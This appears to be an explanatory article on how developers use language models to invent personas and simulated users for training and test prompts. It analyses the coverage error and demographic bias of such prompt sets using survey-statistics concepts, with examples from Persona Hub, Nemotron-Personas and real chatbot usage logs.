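# Whose Requests Are Represented When Language Models Invent Simulated Users

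## How a model invents users and writes their requests

AI developers need examples of what people ask in order to train and test their models, and many now have a language model write those examples. Usually, the developer gives the model a persona, which is a short description of an imagined person, and asks for a request that this person might type. The result is called a persona-generated prompt. If the model plays the person for a whole conversation, it is called a simulated user.

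In a widely used example from *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent gave a model the persona "a moving company driver". The model wrote a polite request of about forty words for step-by-step instructions on getting a grand piano from a third-floor apartment to the ground floor. The request also mentions a full list of equipment, best practices for the stairs, and the need to avoid damaging the piano or the building. The same paper draws on WildChat, a collection of logged conversations between real people and ChatGPT, and one of its sample requests reads, in full, "Name the actual galaxy inside Hoag's object galaxy". A real driver could well ask about the piano, but perhaps in far fewer words and with a typo.

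### From persona to prompt set

A developer starts with a set of personas, either downloaded or generated. Developers use personas mainly because models repeat themselves. Without them, a model asked for 10,000 customer queries returns variations on the same few imagined people, according to *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, a June 2026 guide from NVIDIA, a chip maker that also trains open models. Putting a different persona in each instruction is an easy way to vary the outputs.

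Next the developer inserts each persona into an instruction. In the simplest version, Ge and colleagues tell the model to guess what the person might ask an assistant to do. In a more elaborate version, they first show the model some real requests, each with a persona that a model has inferred from it. For the galaxy question, the inferred persona is an amateur or professional astronomer interested in oddly shaped galaxies, and the description is several times as long as the question. Ge and colleagues say that the elaborate version yields prompts closer to those of real users, but they report no measurement of this, and the method requires real requests.

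For research on which brands chatbots recommend, Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk (2026), in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, built a set of about a million imaginary buyers and had a model write about five search queries for each. Almost 113,000 of the buyers, 10.9% of the total, had stated ages below 13. Their queries were mostly ones a parent or caregiver would write, such as "best stacking blocks for 1 year old", so the ages in the persona file misstate the ages of the people asking.

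Developers then prune the personas. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk started with roughly 40 million persona descriptions from four public collections. They first compared the wording and removed near-copies, which left about 4.2 million. They then compared meanings using embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together), which left about one million. Developers also prune the generated requests, using programs that check the format or a second model that scores quality. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's tool for building such datasets. In one of the team's projects, which paired plain-English requests with database queries, pruning left 96,500 of 300,000 candidates.

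Pruning the raw descriptions changes the mix of simulated users. Suppose the descriptions include five hundred nearly identical software engineers and one lighthouse keeper. Removing duplicates leaves about one of each, so the set becomes more varied but no longer shows how common each kind of person was. Greco and colleagues warn that quality filters can skew a well-balanced set by removing difficult, rare or dialect-specific cases. They recommend auditing the rejected records as well as the accepted ones.

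As an optional last step, a model can write the later turns of the conversation as well as the first request. When NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model to use software tools, one language model played the user and another played the agent. NVIDIA gave the user model a persona and the set of tools for that conversation, so that its goals and manner of speaking would follow from the persona.

### Personas from web text

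Ge and colleagues built the Persona Hub collection by showing a model pieces of text from the web and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. The model inferred a pediatric nurse from a clinical guideline on injections for children, and a machine-learning researcher from a passage on the mathematics of neural networks. More detailed texts led to more specific personas.

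Ge and colleagues mention children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew as people who leave little trace on the web. To include them, the team asked the model who was close to each existing persona. The nurse led to a child with a chronic illness, and a shelter worker led to a beggar. They ran six rounds of this, based on the theory that six links of acquaintance connect any two people, and had 1,015,863,523 personas left after removing those that were too similar in wording or meaning.

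The billion personas equal about 13% of the world's population in number, but Ge and colleagues did not match the shares of ages, countries or occupations to those of any population. Their central claim is that the personas are varied enough to draw out nearly every perspective that a language model contains. They have some evidence for this. When two personas had a similarity of 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical, the maths problems generated from them mostly had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. A small model trained on 1.07 million persona-generated maths problems scored 64.9% on a standard test of competition mathematics, matching a version of GPT-4 from the period.

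They also suggest that companies could use the personas to predict reactions to a product, and governments to predict the public's response to a law. The way the personas were built doesn't support these uses, because the method doesn't measure how many readers each web page stands for, and the relationship step adds whichever relatives and colleagues the model happens to produce. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), a study that used the collection to vary how models label text, found that some entries describe groups and institutions rather than individual people.

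### Personas from official statistics

Before generating any prose for a persona in Nemotron-Personas, NVIDIA draws scores for five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each score comes from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pipeline converts it into a label and a short description. A score of 65 or more, which about 7% of draws reach, is labeled "very high".

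The second stage supplies age, sex, place, education, marital status and occupation. Drawing each of these separately would produce absurd people; NVIDIA's example is a three-year-old surgeon with a thirty-year marriage. So the pipeline uses a probabilistic graphical model, a network that records how the likelihood of one attribute depends on others. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, who built a far larger persona collection on the same principle, give the general form for a persona *x* with *d* attributes:

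$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{Pa}(i)})$$

Pa(*i*) stands for the "parents" of attribute *i*, the attributes on which it directly depends. A program draws the parents first, then draws each attribute given its parents' values, so that education, for instance, depends on age. If the network has no link between two attributes, the designer has assumed that neither directly influences the other.

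In the third stage, a language model reads the record and writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. In the fourth, a second call to a model turns all this into nine descriptions of the person, including a professional one, a financial one and one as a patient. The American edition draws on Census Bureau tables and name statistics and covers more than 560 occupations. By August 2026, the collection had grown to ten regional datasets.

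NVIDIA claims to represent a population. Its launch announcement, *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), describes the collection as the first open set of synthetic personas aligned with real demographic, geographic and personality traits. Using population statistics makes a difference, since Greco and colleagues report that a language model working without them failed to reproduce even the age distribution of the United States. But they also concede that drawing from set distributions does not guarantee a match to a real population. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found that the Korean edition matches official figures on age, sex and province individually, but that three of the combinations Bae checked do not match. No official figures are used after the second stage, so hobbies, ambitions and ailments come from what the language model associates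 with such a person. A census counts residents, so even a perfect match to it would not show which of them use a chatbot or what they ask.

Other collections are based more closely on observed behaviour. *Synthia* (2025) derives personas from the posts of users on the social network Bluesky, and *DeepPersona* takes its list of human attributes from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT. The public set of a million personas from Li and colleagues combines 400,000 sampled personas with 599,847 derived from records of real people. More than half of the latter come from Wikipedia biographies, which are an unlikely source of ordinary users. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these sources do not represent the population, and they chose the sampled personas to bring the mix of ages, regions, genders and urban or rural residence closer to published figures.

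### Training data, test sets and simulated users

The largest use by volume is training. Greco and colleagues report that NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model from December 2025, uses the American personas for general chat and safety data. The safety data includes requests that the model should refuse. NVIDIA reasons that all sorts of people make sensitive requests, and that a model trained only on obviously suspicious phrasings may fail to refuse the same request when it is worded innocently. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, generated about 220,000 instruction records from the same personas for each of the training mixtures behind its Olmo 3 Think models.

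Test sets need fewer personas. ProactBench, a 2026 test of whether assistants notice what a user needs but has not asked for, uses 50 profiles to produce 198 dialogues, with 624 moments when the assistant should act. The Japanese company APTO used Japanese personas to write attack prompts about elderly users. Greco and colleagues report that six of 100 such prompts succeeded before safety training and none did afterwards, though this result covers only the attacks that the generator produced.

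Tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, often need a user who replies. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on its latest models, includes results on τ³-Bench, which tests how well an agent uses its tools while talking with a user. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 played the user in the domains from τ²-Bench, the test's predecessor, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did so in the banking domain. Alignment audits, which look for deception or other misconduct in a model, also simulate users. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source audit tool, an auditing model plays the user.

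Simulated users can also test finished products. In one trial, Li and colleagues had three different models take turns playing personas who asked a single assistant for a multi-day meal plan and then said how likely they were to follow it. With GPT 5.5 playing the personas, 66% of the "empty nesters" gave the most common answer about following the plan, compared with 46% of the "career changers". Neither this difference nor any other association remained significant after the team corrected for testing 82 attributes. They also note that they had not weighted the personas to resemble any real population.

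### Why developers invent users, and why the mix matters

Privacy is one reason to invent users. Real requests contain names, illnesses and company secrets, while synthetic records have "no link to real people", according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA*. That holds best for personas that come from aggregate statistics. Greco and colleagues caution that private details can leak into the output when a pipeline starts from individual records.

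Developers also simulate users to save money and time. Li and colleagues point out that recruiting and scheduling human participants can take weeks, while simulated users return first results within hours, and the developer can rerun the same group after every change to the product. They still consider human studies necessary before anyone applies the conclusions to real populations.

The hardest reason to get around is that a product has no production traffic (the requests that real users send to a deployed system) before launch. Ge and colleagues offer personas as a remedy for this cold start. This is also when a developer has the least to check the invented requests against.

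The mix of requests in training matters because a model that handles one set of requests well may not handle another, even when only the wording differs. Greco and colleagues report that early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models varied in accuracy on identical questions by as much as 15 percentage points, depending on how the instructions were phrased. NVIDIA then trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a mixture in which three quarters of the prompts had varied wording, and this sensitivity fell by about half.

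The mix of purposes among simulated users affects which failures a test can reveal. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk labelled 78.3% of their imaginary buyers as seeking information, and warn against treating that share as an estimate of live traffic. If a developer ignored the warning and used the queries as a test, the score would mostly reflect how well a system answers questions. Only 4.3% of the buyers are trying to complete a purchase, so if the system failed mainly on those requests, the average would hardly change. If the generator had produced no such buyers, the score would not measure how well the system serves them, however many queries the test contained.

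## Coverage error, and deciding whose requests should count

If a generator never produces a certain kind of buyer, survey researchers would call the gap undercoverage. They have dealt with this problem for most of a century, because no list of voters or households is complete, and they have worked out how far it can distort a result. Their vocabulary comes from total survey error, a framework that sorts errors in an estimate by the step at which they arise. Robert Groves and colleagues give a standard version in a 2009 textbook, and *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) sets out that version before adapting it to social media data. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), a task-force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, still relies on the framework to assess the benefits and risks of AI in surveys.

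### The steps at which a survey goes wrong

A survey starts with a target population, the people it should describe, such as all adults in a country. The researcher then needs a frame, a list or procedure from which to draw the sample. Telephone directories and population registers are typical frames, and they never match the target exactly. A telephone directory omits people who have no telephone (undercoverage) and includes business numbers, which belong to nobody in the target population (overcoverage). Coverage error is the resulting difference between the estimate and the truth. Groves and colleagues point out that it exists before anyone draws a sample, so interviewing everyone on the list would not remove it.

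With invented users, the frame is whatever the generator is able and likely to produce, which depends on the model, the persona file, the wording of the instruction and the filters that run afterwards. If the model never writes as someone who mixes Hindi and English in one sentence, those people's requests are outside the frame. Overcoverage is just as easy to find. Persona Hub, for example, includes institutions. Whether an entry is a mistake depends on the target population. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk's child buyers don't belong in a set meant to represent people who type shopping queries, but they might belong in one meant to represent the people who receive the toys.

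Other errors can produce an equally wrong score but call for different remedies:

| Error | In a survey | With invented requests | Does a larger set help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The list omits some people or includes outsiders | The generator never writes some requests, or writes requests that no real user would send | No |
| Sampling | A random draw happens to differ from the full list | One batch of prompts happens to differ from the generator's usual output | Yes |
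| Nonresponse | People on the list refuse or never pick up | The model declines to write the request | No |
| Measurement | A respondent misremembers or shades the answer | The persona is plausible, but such a person would type something else | No |

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows only if the draw is fair. A procedure that gives some people on the list a lower chance of selection than others adds a systematic error that a larger sample doesn't remove. Groves and colleagues also list adjustment error, which researchers introduce when they weight some answers more heavily to repair a sample but choose the wrong weights.

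The best-known case of a bad sampling frame is the poll that the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, ran before the 1936 presidential election. It approached ten million people, drawn from its own readership, telephone lists and club memberships, and about 2.4 million replied. The poll predicted a decisive win for the Republican, Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt took 62% of the votes cast for the two men. Poorer voters were less likely to own a telephone or belong to a club, so the lists contained too few of them.

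But the lists were only part of the problem, because just 24% of the people on them answered. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's software for correcting biased samples, cite research that attributes most of the error to this nonresponse. People who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to take the time to mail a reply, so a better list alone would not have saved the poll. Similarly, a developer who swaps one persona file for a more accurate one can be disappointed if the main fault is in what the model writes once it has the persona.

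### How much a missing group matters

Let *W* be the share of the target population that the frame omits. Write $\bar{Y}_c$ for the average among the covered members, such as the assistant's failure rate on their requests, and $\bar{Y}_m$ for the average among the missing ones. The true average is a mixture of the two:

$$\bar{Y} = (1-W)\,\bar{Y}_c + W\,\bar{Y}_m$$

A study that reaches only the covered group, and does everything else perfectly, reports $\bar{Y}_c$. Subtracting the true average from that gives the bias:

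$$\bar{Y}_c - \bar{Y} = W\,(\bar{Y}_c - \bar{Y}_m)$$

In words, the bias is the missing share times the difference between the covered and the missing group.

Suppose that 20% of real requests are of a kind the generator never writes, such as messages about an attachment the user forgot to include. The assistant fails on 12% of those and on 3% of all other requests. The test contains only the other requests, so the measured failure rate is 3%. The true rate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8%, so users would encounter failures 60% more often than the developer expects. The formula gives the same gap, 0.2 × (3 − 12) = −1.8 percentage points.

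If the assistant handled forgotten attachments as well as everything else, leaving out a fifth of all requests would not bias this estimate. Whether a prompt set is representative therefore depends on what is being measured. The same set can give the right average reply length and the wrong failure rate, because the missing requests differ from the rest in how often the assistant fails but not in how long its replies are.

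An average failure rate can hide a severe problem in a small group of requests. If the simulated users leave out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real requests, and the assistant fails on half of those, the average is biased by only about half a percentage point. The average is a poor measure when those failures are dangerous.

Surplus prompts also distort the score. If requests that nobody would send make up a quarter of the test, and the assistant fails on only 1% of them, the reported failure rate in the first example drops from 3% to 2.5%.

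The developer knows $\bar{Y}_c$ from the test but not how often the assistant would fail on the missing requests. An estimate of the missing share is still enough to bound the overall failure rate, because the rate on the missing requests must lie between 0 and 100%. If a fifth of requests are missing, the true rate in the example could be from 2.4% to 22.4%. If 1% are missing, it must be between about 3% and 4%.

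### Why more prompts do not help

Enlarging a set of invented prompts does not correct coverage error, although a developer who doubts the set's quality may try it because prompts are cheap to generate. In the example, a test with 1,000 prompts would give a conventional 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9% to 4.1%. With 100,000 prompts, the interval would shrink to between 2.9% and 3.1%. Both intervals miss the true rate of 4.8%, but the narrower one makes the wrong estimate look much more certain.

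Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, turned this into an exact identity. Take a population of *N* members, each with a value *G*; here *G* is 1 if the assistant fails on a request and 0 if it succeeds. Let *R* be 1 for members who are in the data and 0 for the rest, and let *f* = *n*/*N* be the fraction in the data. The average in the data is the population mean of *R* × *G* divided by the population mean of *R*, which is *f*. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable like *R* is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Putting these together:

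$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f} = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The quality term $\rho_{R,G}$, the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being in the data and having a high value. Problem difficulty is how much the values vary. The identity is purely algebraic, so it holds however the data came about.

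Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation between taking part and the answer given to around $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a population of $N$. For the 140 million or so Americans who voted in 2016, that is about 0.00008. When people select themselves, the correlation can be much larger, and in a large population even a slight correlation causes large errors. Using a large survey from the 2016 election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

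That figure is an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would have the same average squared error. When the population is large, it is roughly

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho_{R,G}^2}$$

The same reasoning applies to the assistant. Suppose the covered prompts are as good as real requests, and the only requests missing are those with forgotten attachments. A test with 1,000 prompts is then as informative as about 129 requests drawn at random from real traffic. Adding 99,000 more prompts raises that to about 141, a gain of about 12 real requests.

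Nobody can calculate the correlation from the data set alone, because *R* equals 1 for every item in it. Meng could calculate it for the election because the votes were eventually counted. A developer likewise needs information from outside the prompt set, such as a modest sample of real requests.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that the identity concerns only the error in a population average and leaves out measurement error. They were defending their own survey, which collected about 250,000 responses a week in the United States through Facebook during the COVID-19 pandemic. Critics using Meng's method had calculated that a week of responses was as accurate as a random sample of 20 people for estimating the national vaccination rate.

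Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that the survey overestimated vaccination. But they had designed it to detect changes and local outbreaks, and a bias that stays about the same from week to week does little harm to that purpose. They also checked how well it ranked the states by vaccination rate on a date when it was doing badly by that measure. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well, which is far fewer than 250,000 but far more than 20.

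This matters for prompt sets because developers often only want to know whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. A biased set can show this if the bias is about the same for both versions, but it can be misleading if an update affects the missing requests differently. Suppose an update cuts failures on the covered requests from 3% to 2% but raises them on the missing ones from 12% to 20%. The test shows an improvement, while the true failure rate rises from 4.8% to 5.6%.

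### Where the survey analogy strains

An invented request isn't a member of any population. In a telephone survey, every respondent is a real person who was on a list, called the frame, and had a known chance of selection. Hou and Wang (2026) write in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that the frame and these inclusion probabilities connect the sample to the target population. Researchers use the probabilities to weight the answers, so that someone with half the usual chance of selection counts double, and to calculate the margin of error.

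The request about moving a grand piano from the third floor has no such probability, because no real driver sent it. Asking how many drivers it stands for is meaningless. Strictly speaking, Meng's identity doesn't apply to a set of invented prompts. The effective sample size calculation above relied on the false assumption that the covered prompts were as good as real ones, and the result would usually be worse without it.

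Hou and Wang offer a substitute that does carry over. They describe a simulated survey as the product of two parts:

$$Q(x, y) = Q_X(x) \times Q(y \mid x)$$

The term $Q_X(x)$ is the mix of profiles, and $Q(y \mid x)$ is what the model produces for a given profile, which is an answer in their case and a request in the case of invented users. The developer can control the mix directly, for example by copying it from a census, but the model's output for each profile needs a separate check against what real people with that profile write. Repeated generation gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to write, but it doesn't reduce the difference between that and what people write. A margin of error calculated from repeated generation therefore describes uncertainty about the model's output and doesn't include that difference.

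Errors in the two parts can also cancel. Suppose that, for the assistant with the true failure rate of 4.8%, the generator does write messages about forgotten attachments, but they make up 30% of the test instead of 20%. The invented messages are also clearer than real ones, so the assistant fails on 9% of them instead of 12%. The measured failure rate is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8%, which is correct, but anyone who used the test to decide where the assistant needs work would still underestimate the failure rate on these messages by a quarter. Hou and Wang warn that simulated surveys can likewise get the population average right but the differences between subgroups wrong.

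Undercoverage is less clear-cut with simulated users than in a survey. A person who isn't in the telephone directory has no chance of receiving a call, whereas a language model can in principle write almost any request, though some are very improbable. If a model writes a certain kind once in 100,000 attempts, a set of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of containing one. For the developer this is as bad as no chance, and a filter that deletes such prompts makes the probability exactly zero. The remedy is easier than in a survey because the developer can instruct the model to write the missing kind, but it is difficult to know that it is missing.

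*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes the respondent coverage gap, Kumagae and Kaneko's measure of how much of the human range models leave out. It takes each human respondent's complete set of answers and finds how far away the nearest simulated set is, relative to the distances between humans. On two American social surveys, all six language models tested left human respondents uncovered. In the main analysis they did worse than a crude baseline that drew each answer independently from the human totals. Requests to an assistant may behave differently from survey answers, but the result shows that a generator can miss types of people even when the questionnaire is fixed and the possible answers are few.

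The most direct attempt to apply the survey framework to language models is TS2E, short for total simulated survey error. Indira Sen, the first author of TED-On, published it with Georg Ahnert and other colleagues in 2026. TS2E assigns each error in a simulated survey to the design stage that causes it, and keeps the survey framework's division between errors of representation and errors of measurement. This helps someone with a bad result work out which choice to change, which is more useful than asking whether simulation works.

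Its case study concerns vote choice in the 2024 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. Suchecki and Florès report that performance depended most strongly and consistently on whether the personas included political attitudes such as party identification and ideology. This is plausible, since a voter's party nearly reveals their vote. Hou and Wang caution that supplying such attributes changes the task if the intended application starts from demographics alone. With invented requests, the nearest equivalent of party identification is probably what the person wants from the assistant, which no census records.

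### People, messages or future users

These errors can't be measured until somebody defines the target population, and researchers who use personas often leave it vague. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies published at leading AI and human-computer interaction conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. Two researchers assessed each study against a checklist. In 27 of the studies (43%), the personas represented an undifferentiated general population. A quarter of the studies targeted users of a platform, such as a particular Reddit forum, and smaller numbers targeted people in a particular place, occupation or patient group. Another 11% dealt with simulated or fictional people, such as film characters, who have no population to match.

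Only 22 of the 63 studies discussed in their main text whether the personas were representative. About half mentioned no sociodemographic attribute there, and 21 used an existing persona data set unchanged. In 38 studies the interaction would rarely occur, for instance because the researchers told the model outright that the user was a liberal who opposed military expansion. Batzner and colleagues found the studies by searching for the word "persona" in titles and abstracts, and left out preprints and workshop papers. Many of the studies were about personalising a model's replies rather than inventing test prompts. The review is good evidence of habits in academic research but little evidence of what AI companies do internally.

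"The general population" could mean everyone in the world, everyone in one country, or everyone who uses a chatbot. A developer who settles on the users of one system still has to choose what to count.

Suppose an assistant has 100 users. In one month, 90 of them send 2 requests each and the other 10 send 42 each, so a tenth of the users send 420 of the 600 requests, or 70%. Suppose also that the heavy users have learned how to phrase their requests, and the assistant fails on only 2% of them, against 10% for everyone else. The failure rate is then 4.4% if every request counts equally (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%) and 9.2% if every user counts equally (0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10%).

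Both figures are correct. The 4.4% figure is the right one for predicting how many bad replies the assistant will give next month. The 9.2% figure is closer to what a typical user experiences, so it is more relevant if the developer wants to know whether the product works for most customers.

Each message has equal weight in production logs by default, while each person has equal weight in a set with one invented request per persona. A direct comparison will therefore show differences even if the generator has imitated every user perfectly. To correct for this, the developer can weight each logged message by one divided by the number of messages its sender wrote.

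Sen and colleagues point out the same problem in social media research, where researchers cannot treat each post as an independent report from a different person. The 600 requests above come from 100 people, and ten of those people made most of them, so a margin of error that assumes 600 strangers will usually be too narrow. Some records can't be corrected for this because the service keeps only a changing network address, so nobody can tell which messages came from the same person.

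Before launch, the only possible target population is people who might use the system later, and this can remain the better target after launch. Someone who got a useless reply and never came back appears in the log with one message, while a satisfied user might have fifty, so a developer who tunes the assistant to the log will improve it for the people it already suits.

User bases also change quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's records, estimated users' gender from their first names. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of active users with a classifiable name had a typically masculine one. By June 2025, slightly more than half had a typically feminine one. A prompt set that matched ChatGPT's users in early 2023 would no longer have matched them two years later.

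Deciding whose requests should count is partly a value judgment, which statistics can't settle. Suppose a city's benefits office is preparing an assistant, and 5% of claimants would write in a minority language. A proportional test would give them 5% of the prompts, so poor service to them would hardly affect the score. The office may decide that it owes these claimants the same standard of service as everyone else, and set a separate target for them with enough prompts to measure it. Either way, it helps to write the target down in a form that someone could check, such as "requests that adult claimants in the city would type in the first six months, with each claimant counted once."

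### What the records of real use contain

Chatterji and colleagues provide the broadest picture of what people ask a chatbot. They ran automated classifiers over a sample of about a million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so no researcher had to read them. By the end of that period, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of use, and computer programming for only 4.2%. Among adults who stated their age, 18- to 25-year-olds sent almost half of the messages.

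The sample covers only consumer accounts, not business or education plans. The team also excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who said they were under 18 or had opted out of having their chats used for training. People may well opt out or delete a conversation because it is sensitive. If so, the published shares understate medical, legal and intimate requests.

Users of another company's chatbot can make very different requests. In a September 2025 report in its *Economic Index* series, Anthropic classified 36% of conversations with its Claude assistant as computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding. The two companies classify conversations differently, but that can't explain a gap of this size. Anyone building a prompt set to match "real users" therefore has to specify which users, even among those of popular chatbots.

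A third report, *State of AI*, uses a different unit, tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, published it in December 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens early in 2025 to more than half late in the year. A coding session can use thousands of times as many tokens as a question about a recipe, so programming could still be a small share of messages and an even smaller share of people. All of these figures are about a year old or more, and usage changed so much within a single year that they are probably out of date.

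Company reports like these publish shares, not the requests themselves, so anyone who wants to compare wording needs actual conversations. *WildChat* (2024) describes one of the largest public collections, with about a million conversations from around 200,000 network addresses. Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected them by offering free access to ChatGPT models to anyone who agreed to be recorded. They did this through a page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose visitors are more likely than most people to work with computers. The page also required no account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that could identify them. As a result, the collection probably contains too much toxic material and too little of what people ask at work.

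LMSYS-Chat-1M is similar in size but has a narrower range of users. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected its million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023. The conversations came from a demonstration site for their own model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. Zheng and colleagues say that most of the users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models. Such people ask riddles and trick questions to test a model, and they may have no use for the answer. The conversations also predate most of what people now use chatbots for.

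Neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M records its users' age, occupation or education. A developer can use them to check whether invented requests look like real ones, but not whether an invented retired teacher asks what retired teachers ask. The best-known source for that is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through a website for paid research participants. Each person filled in a detailed survey and then held up to six conversations with a selection of 21 models, producing about 8,000 conversations linked to the people surveyed.

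Getting this link meant arranging the conversations. Participants wrote in English, whatever they speak at home, and took part for payment rather than because they needed help. Kirk and colleagues asked them to devote some conversations to their values and others to controversial topics, and left only the rest open. PRISM can therefore show how people from different groups approach the same kind of conversation, but not how often any of them would start one. A developer needs that frequency to calculate the share of requests that a generator is missing.

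## Checking the personas against population figures

Since logs such as WildChat don't show users' backgrounds, a developer has to check the personas directly. If the target population is the residents or workers of a country, the developer can compare the personas with official statistics. This checks the mix of profiles but not what the model writes for each one.

### Single attributes and combinations

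The first step is to turn each persona into a row of a table, with columns for age, sex, place, occupation and anything else that matters. Nemotron-Personas comes with such columns, but free-text collections often lack the information. Bae searched a million Persona Hub entries for people whose sex was clear and who had one of four common occupations, and found only 1,591, whose mix is little evidence of the mix in the other 99.8%.

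The next step is to compare the share of each category with an official figure. Total variation distance is a convenient summary. It adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares and halves the result:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}|q(c)-p(c)|$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the official share of category *c*, and *q*(*c*) is its share among the personas. If the official shares of three age groups are 30%, 40% and 30%, and the personas have 35%, 40% and 25%, the distance is 5 percentage points. Song and Hong (2026) explain in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* that this distance is also a limit, so no group formed from these categories can have a share that is off by more than 5 points.

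Researchers often check personas against population figures only one attribute at a time. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026), a social simulation, compares gender and age with reference figures for Canada and the United States and rates the agreement "excellent" or "high", though it presents this as a check on the implementation and not on realism. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), a collection of invented people for testing AI agents, allows gaps of up to 10 percentage points in a category, but it publishes that tolerance and acknowledges that the check does not validate combinations of attributes. Sometimes combined figures are not available. The only source for the personas in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gave separate percentages for age, race, education and religion.

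Matching each attribute separately can still produce the wrong people. Suppose a town has 200 workers, and a developer generates 200 personas to represent them:

| | Women in the town | Men in the town | Women among personas | Men among personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 90 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Electricians | 10 | 90 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both groups have 100 women, 100 men, 100 care workers and 100 electricians, so their marginal distributions match. However, women electricians and male care workers are both three times as common among the personas as they should be. The total variation distance is zero for sex and occupation separately, but 20 percentage points for the two together.

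Nobody can check every combination of attributes, because each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Two sexes, six age groups and the 17 provinces of South Korea already make 204. A developer has to choose which combinations to check, based on which are most likely to affect what people ask.

### What models fill in by default

Without official figures, a language model has to fill in each persona's demographics itself. To measure the results, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, prompted GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, with no instructions about balance. They compared more than 1.5 million personas with 2023 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

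Averaged across all occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high. The models could produce the second gap by adding Hispanic workers to every occupation by a similar amount, or by adding them mainly where they are already common, which exaggerates a stereotype.

To separate a general shift in a group's share from exaggerated differences between occupations, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve for each group relating its share among the personas to its official share in each occupation. The curve's height at a typical occupation gives the general shift. Its slope shows whether the models exaggerate the differences between occupations. A slope of 1 means they are as large as in reality.

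| Group | Average gap (points) | Shift at a typical occupation (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | 2.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | 0.11 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | 1.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | 3.10 |

The surplus of Asian workers is small in a typical occupation but very large in a few scientific and professional ones, reaching 87 points among Mistral's biologists. The curve for Black workers is almost flat because the models left them out of most occupations, with exceptions such as GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers.

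Part of the White deficit comes from a difference in counting. The Bureau also counts Hispanic workers under a race, usually White, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of personas more than one label. A persona labelled only "Hispanic" therefore lowers the White share, even if the Bureau would have counted that person in both groups. The difference in counting doesn't explain the surplus of Hispanic workers, because the official Hispanic figure already includes everyone who identifies as Hispanic.

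The models mostly assigned one gender per occupation. In the median occupation, every persona from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender, as did 99% of GPT-4's and 89% of Gemini's. If a model makes every electrician a man, the simulated requests will include none from women electricians.

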